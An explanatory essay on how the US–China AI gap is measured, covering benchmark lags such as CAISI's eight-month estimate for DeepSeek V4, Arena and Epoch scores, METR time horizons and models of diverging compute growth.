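# Which US–China AI Gap Matters for Strategy

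## Five things "the AI gap" can mean

The United States and China develop almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Most governments, investors and journalists who compare the two give "the AI gap" as one number, either a percentage or the number of months China is behind. People who quote this number often mean different things by it, which matters because it bears on decisions such as which chips American companies may sell abroad.

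Three reports from autumn 2026 show the problem. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), from the Chinese state's English-language newspaper, put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), an analysis for a computer-hardware news site, warned that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), by a machine-learning researcher, placed the strongest publicly downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best models on public sale. Someone who read only the headlines might think that China had caught up, fallen far behind and then partly recovered within eight weeks.

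### What the three numbers measured

The 3% figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which compared scores on LiveBench, a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks with gradable answers). In September, V4.1 Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4, according to the wire story in 14ymedio's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE UU en IA* (2026). The 2.3-point gap is just under 3% of the leader's score. In the same series, the gap was 15% early in the year and 9% in May. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* covered the previous record, in June.

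Bloomberg Intelligence writes for investors, and its analyst Robert Lea concluded that Chinese firms would win more of the market. The percentage is good enough for that purpose, but it doesn't show how long DeepSeek would need to make up 2.3 points. Scores also can't exceed 100, so strong models bunch together near the top, and small differences in score can hide larger ones in ability. Only three Chinese companies had a model in the top 15. Even China Daily quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy, on the weaknesses of Chinese models in harder reasoning and in using software tools.

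The nine months is a conditional forecast. It appears to come from researchers at DeepSeek, who estimated internally in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), published the day before Ahmed's piece. Distillation means training one model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one, and American companies have been working to stop Chinese rivals from doing this with their models. In September the same hardware site, Tom's Hardware, had run the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That headline reported a measurement, while the November one described what might happen without distillation, so the difference between them does not mean that China fell five months further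 behind.

Raschka's three months is also a measurement. It is a backward-looking lag, the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had a score that a public American model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November, so almost a third of the 93 days is time since the release. Raschka also compared downloadable models with commercial ones rather than China with America. By the same method, the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison excludes models that laboratories have not released.

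### Training, weights and chips

To train a model, a developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and has it repeatedly predict pieces of text, code or images. After each round, a program adjusts the weights so that the next predictions are slightly better. Later stages reward the model for useful answers and for finishing tasks. Training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and engineers measure it as training compute, the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into one model. Running the finished model for users takes more computing power, known as inference compute.

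Training produces what is essentially a very large file. If the developer publishes it, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight. A closed model is unpublished, and customers can use it only through the developer's own service or licensed hosts. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, keeps that term for developers who also release the training data and code, which few do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe. The best-known Chinese developers publish weights and the leading American ones mostly do not, so people often treat a comparison of open and closed models as a comparison of the two countries. A later case covers the errors this causes.

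The measured gap depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions and 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. Combining many benchmarks reduces some of this distortion. Epoch AI, a research group that does this, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

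Chips matter here because the United States restricts China's access to them. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and the machines that make such chips. It has revised the rules many times since. Chinese companies have responded by buying Chinese chips, getting more out of each calculation, distilling American models and renting Nvidia hardware in other countries. A Commerce Department rule aimed at these rentals took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires Chinese companies to get a licence to use clusters abroad equal to roughly 750 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips. Moonshot AI has cancelled a $150 million deal for computing in Indonesia, according to The News International. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports,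 citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely.

### The five candidates

All three autumn numbers are about model quality, which is only one of the ways a country can be ahead in AI.

**Frontier model capability** is what the most capable general models in existence can do. Analysts express it as a benchmark score or as months behind the leader, and nearly always leave out unreleased models because they cannot test them. This gap matters most to anyone who wants their country to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Most observers think the United States is slightly ahead. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical survey,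 called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. Rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

**Compute** is usually measured by a country's national compute stock, which is all the AI computing power its organisations own or control, counted in equivalents of one reference chip such as the H100. It serves most other aims indirectly, by determining how large a model a country can train and how many copies it can run. The American lead is widest in compute. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report by JPMorganChase's Center for Geopolitics, calls hardware the clearest American advantage, but adds that China has a growing edge in the electricity that data centres need.

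**Diffusion**, the spread of AI into everyday use across firms, public services and households, has no single measure. People count the share of companies that use AI, the volume of text that models process, or gains in output per worker. The aim is economic growth and influence abroad, because countries that build on one supplier's models tend to adopt its standards. Many writers give China the advantage, but their evidence is mixed. Fortune (2026), citing the Stanford index, reported that China installed more than 295,000 industrial robots and the United States 34,200, but many industrial robots contain no modern AI. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, and handled about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in 30 days. That figure leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Measuring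 the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, found it unclear which country was ahead.

**Military integration** is the extent to which armed forces have put AI into working systems, units, training and decisions. They do this to deter adversaries, by persuading them that an attack would fail or do the attacker more harm than good, and to win if deterrence fails. Outsiders count contracts, budgets and weapons in service because they have no better measures. Observers commonly assume that the United States leads, but this ranking is the least certain of the five because, as JPMorganChase points out, neither government has a reason to reveal its progress or difficulties.

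**Scientific output** covers research about AI and, increasingly, discoveries that AI systems make in other fields. The research is measured in papers, citations and patents, and the discoveries in solved problems. This measure matters to a government that wants to originate the next methods instead of improving on other people's. China leads on volume. Recorded Future counted 643 papers with authors from Tsinghua University in Beijing at a single leading AI conference series between 2021 and 2024, and found that Chinese inventors file more patents on uses of generative AI in many industries. The United States still leads on the highest-impact patents, according to the Stanford index.

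JPMorganChase's longer list has seven dimensions, including finance, energy and policy. Those three are better treated as causes of the gap. Cheap electricity, for example, gives a country an advantage in AI only when it powers chips, and that advantage is counted under compute.

### Stocks, rates and outcomes

Within any of the five meanings, people also mix up three kinds of quantity. A stock is what a country has at one moment, such as the chips it owns. A rate is how much it adds in a given time, such as chips per year. An outcome is what the AI achieves, such as proving a theorem, reducing the hours a factory needs per car, or intercepting a missile.

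A country can lead in stock while trailing in rate. Suppose one country owns 10 million chips and adds 1 million a year, while its rival owns 2 million and adds 3 million a year. The first country has five times as many chips, but its rival adds three times as many each year, so both will own 14 million after four years. Reporting only the stock would hide that the rival is catching up, while reporting only the rate could suggest that it is already ahead. The robot figures above are a rate, the number installed in a year, though they are easy to misread as the total number in factories.

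Neither quantity determines the outcome. American firms' rate of spending on AI was $490 billion in 2025, by J.P. Morgan's estimate, but in May 2026 JPMorganChase could not find matching productivity gains in figures for the whole economy. The gains may come later, since new equipment often takes years to raise productivity. What counts as an outcome also depends on who is judging. An engineer at DeepSeek may see a score of 81.1 on LiveBench as the result of a year's work, while a finance ministry would see it as an input that becomes valuable once businesses use the model.

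During the Cold War, the United States misjudged even the simplest of these gaps. American leaders feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, a claim about a stock of identifiable objects, but lacked reliable numbers until satellites began photographing the launch sites around 1961. President Johnson later admitted that "we were building things we didn't need to build". Recorded Future thinks current American fears about Chinese AI resemble the missile gap more than the shock of Sputnik, the first satellite. If anything, the comparison understates how hard the AI gap is to measure, because missiles are much easier to count than an economy's use of software.

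### Ahead for what purpose

A gap matters only in relation to a country's goals. President Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins the AI race wins, 14ymedio reported, and he refused to slow development for fear that China would overtake the United States. That makes sense if the first country to build AGI gains an advantage its rivals can never undo. In that case, a three-month lead could be decisive, and the models that matter most are the unreleased ones that public rankings leave out. According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration made a similar assumption and focused its policy mainly on denying China the means to build AGI. Despite the talk of a race, policy under Trump has given more weight to American companies' sales abroad.

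The same three-month gap seems small for other aims. Companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so a slightly older model in wide use may do more for economic growth than the newest one in a few offices. A model gives an armed force no deterrence until the force has built it into a capability that an adversary must take into account. For influence over standards, price and availability can matter more than quality, since developers in other countries build on models they can afford and adapt. The White House's AI Action Plan, as quoted by ThePrint, encourages open models partly because they could "become global standards".

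Some people want American laboratories to slow down so that safety research can catch up, and need to know whether China would overtake those laboratories in the meantime. In a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that these people should ask how large the gap would be after a slowdown, rather than how large it is today. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that Chinese companies derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If the American-derived part is large, an American slowdown would also slow China, and a three-month lead might last much longer than three months; if it is small, the lead would last roughly three months. The DeepSeek researchers' nine-month figure, which made an alarming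 headline in November, is one of the few public estimates that help show how large the American-derived part is.

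## The US government's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4

On 1 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released about a week earlier. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, counting only publicly released models.

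Most people who quote a lag don't show how they calculated it. CAISI published its formula, weights and main scores, so readers can see how it converted test answers into months and where a different choice would have changed the result.

### From test answers to one score

CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method based on item response theory (IRT), which statisticians developed for school and university exams. IRT estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. A plain average of the percentages would have been a poor summary, because a point on a hard test takes more ability than a point on an easy one and different models have taken different tests.

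In CAISI's version, each model has a single ability, θ, and each task has a single difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and at three units higher it is 95%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). CAISI is therefore making the strong assumption that a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

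Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a program estimates them by finding the values that best fit the recorded results. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks together, weighting the five domains equally and the benchmarks within each domain equally. On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week as V4, scored 1,260. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and V4 scored 800, plus or minus 28.

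Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so the 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 should give GPT-5.5 about 12 times V4's odds on any given task (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5). CAISI has since said that 400 points correspond to a tenfold rise in the odds, which would make it 14 times, because the tripling is a rounded figure. The effect on the success rate depends on the task. Where V4 succeeds 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, and where V4 succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58% of the time. But where V4 already succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can add less than five percentage points.

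CAISI's results, as percentages of tasks solved, vary in much this way:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
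| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

On PUMaC 2024, a set of 55 competition problems for secondary-school students, V4 tied with the best American model. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, it was 34 points behind. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since no model can score much above 96%. But a ceiling doesn't explain the small gap on FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, where V4 scored 74%, GPT-5.5 led by only five points and Opus 4.6 did worse than V4. More likely, V4 is relatively good at science and mathematics and relatively weak at hacking, abstract puzzles and long programming jobs, a pattern that a single θ can't represent.

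### From a score to a date

To turn scores into months, CAISI plotted each country's frontier models by release date and score and fitted a straight line to each set. The Chinese line reached a given score about eight months after the American line. CAISI said the American model closest to V4 in performance was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

If GPT-5 would score about 800 on this scale, the top American score rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4's score corresponds to about two weeks. Choices about how to count months and which tests to include affect the eight-month figure far more.

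In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes several quantities that people call "lag". A backward-looking lag, the kind Raschka measured, is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. A trend-line lag is the distance in time between two fitted lines. CAISI's headline figure is a trend-line lag, while its matching of V4 to GPT-5 gives a backward-looking one. The two happened to agree for V4, but lags can differ widely by type. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, a trend-line lag of 6.1 months and a forward-looking lag of 11 months.

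Irregular release dates are one reason for such differences. Developers release models weeks or months apart, so a country's best score rises in steps, and the follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, a few days before V4 came out. Epoch AI gives it 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability built from many benchmarks with a method related to IRT. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 that November. An analyst could reasonably count from GPT-5, the American model just below K2.6, and get a lag of more than eight months, or count from Gemini 3 Pro, the one just above, and get five months.

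New releases also affect each lag differently. A backward-looking lag drops when the follower releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. A release by the leader usually doesn't change it, because the leader passed the follower's level some time ago. GPT-5.5 therefore had no effect on how far V4 trailed by this measure, but it lengthened the forward-looking lag by raising the level DeepSeek had to reach. A trend-line lag moves less, since each release is only one point among many, but a straight line can hide a real change of pace for several releases.

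### Two months, seven months and 2.7%

CAISI contrasted its eight-month figure with a lag of roughly two months, which it inferred from the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to publish. On those, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. DeepSeek never claimed a two-month lag. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that V4 fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests and was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. V4's results on other skills varied. It beat the two-month-old Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests of handling very long texts, but only came close to Anthropic's five-month-old Opus 4.5 in DeepSeek's internal trial of software agents.

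Some outside readers thought DeepSeek had understated how far behind it was. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the model felt further behind than three to six months, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treated it as consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

The difference between two months and eight probably comes more from the choice of tests than from inflated scores. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers reported results five percentage points higher on average than independent testers did, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. But DeepSeek's report left out all three of the tests on which CAISI found the widest gaps.

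CAISI's match between V4 and GPT-5 depends heavily on V4's weak results in hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. In a December 2025 evaluation of an earlier Chinese model, CAISI reported that GPT-5 scored 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% on GPQA and 92% on two of the mathematics tests. V4 beat GPT-5 on all four, by between 3 and 11 points. CAISI may have changed its set-up since then, which would matter most for SWE-Bench. Even so, V4 would very likely have scored higher than GPT-5 overall without those weak results.

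The 2.7% figure that made the gap look "effectively closed" came from a different kind of evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) took it from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. In March the best American model, Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

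That percentage has no useful meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, it would still predict the same votes, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. The same calculation with CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 gives 58%. The 39-point gap is more informative. If Arena follows the chess convention, it means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small difference in voter preference, but the models could still differ greatly on hard tasks, since both can probably handle most of what people ask on such a site. Stanford HAI also warned that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

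Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, using data from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, Epoch took the ECI score of the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Seven months is an average over almost three years, so its closeness to CAISI's figure for spring 2026 is partly luck.

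Epoch's rule also tends to produce shorter lags than CAISI's match with a named older model. For Kimi K2.6, it would count from the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and give a lag of five months instead of eight. Epoch's four-month average for open-weight models since January 2026 corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points, which Epoch compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. CAISI put V4 level with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the leader. The two organisations may therefore agree fairly closely on how much weaker the Chinese models were, and disagree mainly on how many months that difference represents.

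### Can a rival's government be a fair examiner?

CAISI has a stake in the answer. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and its duties include helping to advance American leadership in AI. NIST's September 2025 announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

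Some findings in the V4 evaluation don't fit that message. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones. But V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. Across the seven, V4's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

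Outsiders also can't rerun two of the three tests on which V4 did worst. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC Prize Foundation restricts access to the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used. The secrecy is justified because it keeps the questions out of training data. On the two software tests, V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability, fell from 73% to 41%, so the drop isn't unique to DeepSeek.

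CAISI's main defence is that it committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. It also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out installation errors. These are good safeguards, but GPQA is multiple-choice, so matching that result doesn't prove that CAISI's set-up got the best out of V4 on long tasks that take many steps with software tools. The hacking score is even weaker evidence, because CAISI ran V4 on only part of that test and estimated the 32% with its statistical model.

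Committing to a list of benchmarks in advance also doesn't make the list neutral. Hacking and abstract reasoning each counted for a fifth of the total, although V4 was tested on only one benchmark in each. Averaged by domain, GPT-5.5 led V4 by 20 percentage points. Without those two domains, the lead would have been 9 points. A security agency has good reason to test hacking, and abstract puzzles may reveal skills that a model hasn't simply memorised. But someone buying a model to summarise long contracts or write in Chinese would choose other tests, and DeepSeek reported strong results for long texts. Equal weights are easy to defend against a charge of manipulation, but they don't match any particular user's needs.

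### Later estimates, and what a month can mean

CAISI's next overall comparison was more favourable to China. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluated an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. It judged the model similar overall to the six-month-old GPT-5.2 and similar in hacking to the four-month-old Opus 4.6. By then, Britain's AI Security Institute had also estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking.

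The test scores give less support than the release dates to the conclusion that China gained two months on the United States between May and July. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on all seven software, science and mathematics tests, and V4 did slightly better on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only in hacking, by 39% to 32%. Yet CAISI considered V4 equivalent to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 equivalent to GPT-5.2, which was released four months after GPT-5. CAISI had also changed the tests. Its July results include a new hacking benchmark and omit abstract reasoning, where V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. This change may account for much of the apparent gain.

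An eight-month lag also represents a larger gap in ability now than it did in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that frontier scores had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

Better data would not solve another problem with the figure, which is that a backward-looking lag assumes the leader once had the same abilities the follower has today. That would have to be true if ability were a single quantity that rose over time, but it need not be true when there are several abilities. V4 does better than GPT-5 at competition mathematics, so if the two are level overall, V4 must do worse at something else. An American model with V4's mix of strengths may never have existed. The eight months is best read as a weighted average of several lags, ranging from roughly zero on PUMaC to, presumably, well over eight months in V4's weakest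 domain.

The average is still useful, since models that improve in one domain usually improve in others. CAISI chose its one-ability formula partly because it predicts scores well. The figure is good evidence that V4 was several months behind the American frontier, rather than level with it or years behind. But it is too coarse to show whether China gained or lost a month or two between successive Chinese releases, particularly if the tests changed in between.

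For most decisions, the lag in one domain is more useful. V4's mathematics scores don't help a bank that wants to know when criminals will be able to download a hacking tool as good as today's best closed models. The four-month figure CAISI gave for hacking in July is closer to what the bank needs, but it only measures how old the equivalent American model was. The bank needs the forward-looking lag, which could be considerably longer.

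## METR's time horizons: what a constant lag hides

How long the bank has to wait depends on how much each country's models improve in a month, which a lag in months doesn't show. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in hours of human work, which makes the improvement easier to see.

### Ability in hours of human work

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how it arrives at the figure. It first pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task six times with the help of software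 tools, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ d))

Here d is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. As in CAISI's formula, σ is the logistic function. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, while CAISI infers it from the models' results.

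A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a model works alone. Models usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks and doesn't apply to each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison are also closer to new hires than to someone who knows the project.

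### The November 2026 update

Between 2019 and 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's reporting on METR's latest update. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR had been running out of tasks long enough to test such models, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, noted that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. The uncertainty about one American model was larger than most estimates of China's whole lag. Comparing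 two models that took the same tasks is safer, because some of the errors affect both.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update published on 20 November, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model by trial and error on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but not so easily on choosing a research direction. The doubling time describes progress on work that a program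 can check, and may not hold for work that calls for judgement.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. If all horizons are 2.3 times too long, a comparison of US and Chinese models still gives the right ratio and the right lag in months, but the difference in hours is 2.3 times too large.

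The ratio also has a weakness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

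METR's coverage of Chinese models is limited. It measured Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and every model it added from then until May 2026 was American. Its chart doesn't directly show the current US–China lag, so the arithmetic below uses invented numbers.

### A constant lag, worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that horizons double every four months and the follower is eight months behind. Eight months is two doublings, so the leader's horizon is four times the follower's, say 4 hours against 1 hour. Over the next year, both horizons double three times, growing eightfold. If we set β to 1 for simplicity, the chance of success on a one-hour task is σ(log₂ h), where h is the horizon in hours.

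| Illustrative measure | Today | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 8 months | 8 months |
| Leader's horizon | 4 hours | 32 hours |
| Follower's horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Ratio of horizons | 4 | 4 |
| Difference in horizons | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Gap in success on one-hour tasks | 38 points | 4 points |
| Gap in success on 32-hour tasks | 4 points | 38 points |

On one-hour tasks, the leader succeeds 88% of the time today and the follower 50%. A year later, the rates are 99% and 95%. An analyst using a benchmark of one-hour tasks would report that the follower had nearly caught up, while an analyst using 32-hour tasks would report that the leader was pulling away, even though both were comparing the same two models and the lag had not changed.

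A follower with a constant lag of eight months is always where the leader was eight months ago, so the gap on any measure is whatever the leader has gained on it in the past eight months. The leader's time horizon grows by more hours each month than the month before, so the gap in hours widens. The gap in success rate on one-hour tasks shrinks, because the leader's rate is already near its maximum. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. While that continues, an eight-month lag is a constant gap of about 9 points.

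The percentages depend on β. METR's data imply a β of about 0.6, which gives a flatter curve. On that curve, the gap on one-hour tasks would shrink from 27 points to 9, instead of from 38 to 4. A test so hard that every model fails it shows no gap. If a Chinese model had tried METR's evaluation-design task and failed, it would have tied with the American models.

Even when two models' success rates are close, one can fail several times as often as the other, which matters to anyone who runs a model thousands of times. In the example with β at 1, the follower today fails on one-hour tasks about four times as often as the leader. A year later, their success rates differ by only four percentage points, but the follower fails seven times as often.

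### Compute that grows at different rates

Assuming a constant lag is convenient but may be wrong. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which the leader spends exponentially more on training every year while the follower's budget stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so the follower's effective compute (its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data) still grows, but more slowly than the leader's.

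They start with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls as a power of effective compute C, and the gap between the two developers is

ΔL = A·C_follower^(−α) − A·C_leader^(−α)

where A and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. If both begin with C₀, then after t years the follower has (g_a·g_h)^t·C₀ and the leader has (g_i·g_a·g_h)^t·C₀. The yearly growth factors are about 2.8 for algorithms and data (g_a), 1.36 for hardware (g_h) and 3.0 for the leader's extra investment (g_i). The follower's effective compute thus grows almost fourfold a year and the leader's more than elevenfold. The gap in loss starts at zero, rises to a single peak and then shrinks towards zero, because both terms do. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute, which implies an α of about 0.15. With that value, the gap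 widens for about three and a half years before it starts to close.

The same thing happens on every bounded metric, one with a highest possible value, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. Let P(C) be a bounded metric that never falls as compute C grows, and let M be the lowest value that P never exceeds. Because both developers' compute grows without limit, both scores approach M, and the gap between them goes to zero. This holds however much faster the leader's compute grows.

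For unbounded measures, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, or more exactly if P(C)/log log C tends to zero. (The theorem also requires P to be reasonably well behaved as C grows.) Because compute grows exponentially for both developers, at different rates, log C rises linearly for each, and the ratio between the two values settles at a constant. Taking a second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap on a measure that grows exactly like log log C neither closes nor keeps growing. Such a measure grows extremely slowly. To add 0.69 to log log C, a developer has to square its compute, for example from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ calculations. Unbounded measures of AI ability generally grow faster than that, so the leader keeps its advantage on those.

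Time horizons are one example of how the same improvement in a model can be measured with either a bounded or an unbounded metric. Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time, its time horizon, then has about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 138 at 0.5%. The error rate can't fall below zero, but the horizon has no upper bound because it doubles every time the error rate halves.

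The constant-lag example and the analysis by Fogelson and colleagues agree about fixed tests and disagree about almost everything else:

| Measure | Constant lag | Follower's compute grows more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Success on fixed tasks | Gap closes in the end | Gap closes in the end |
| Score that rises with log C | Gap stays the same | Gap grows |
| Time horizon | Ratio stays the same, difference grows | Ratio and difference both grow |
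| Lag in months | Stays the same | Grows |

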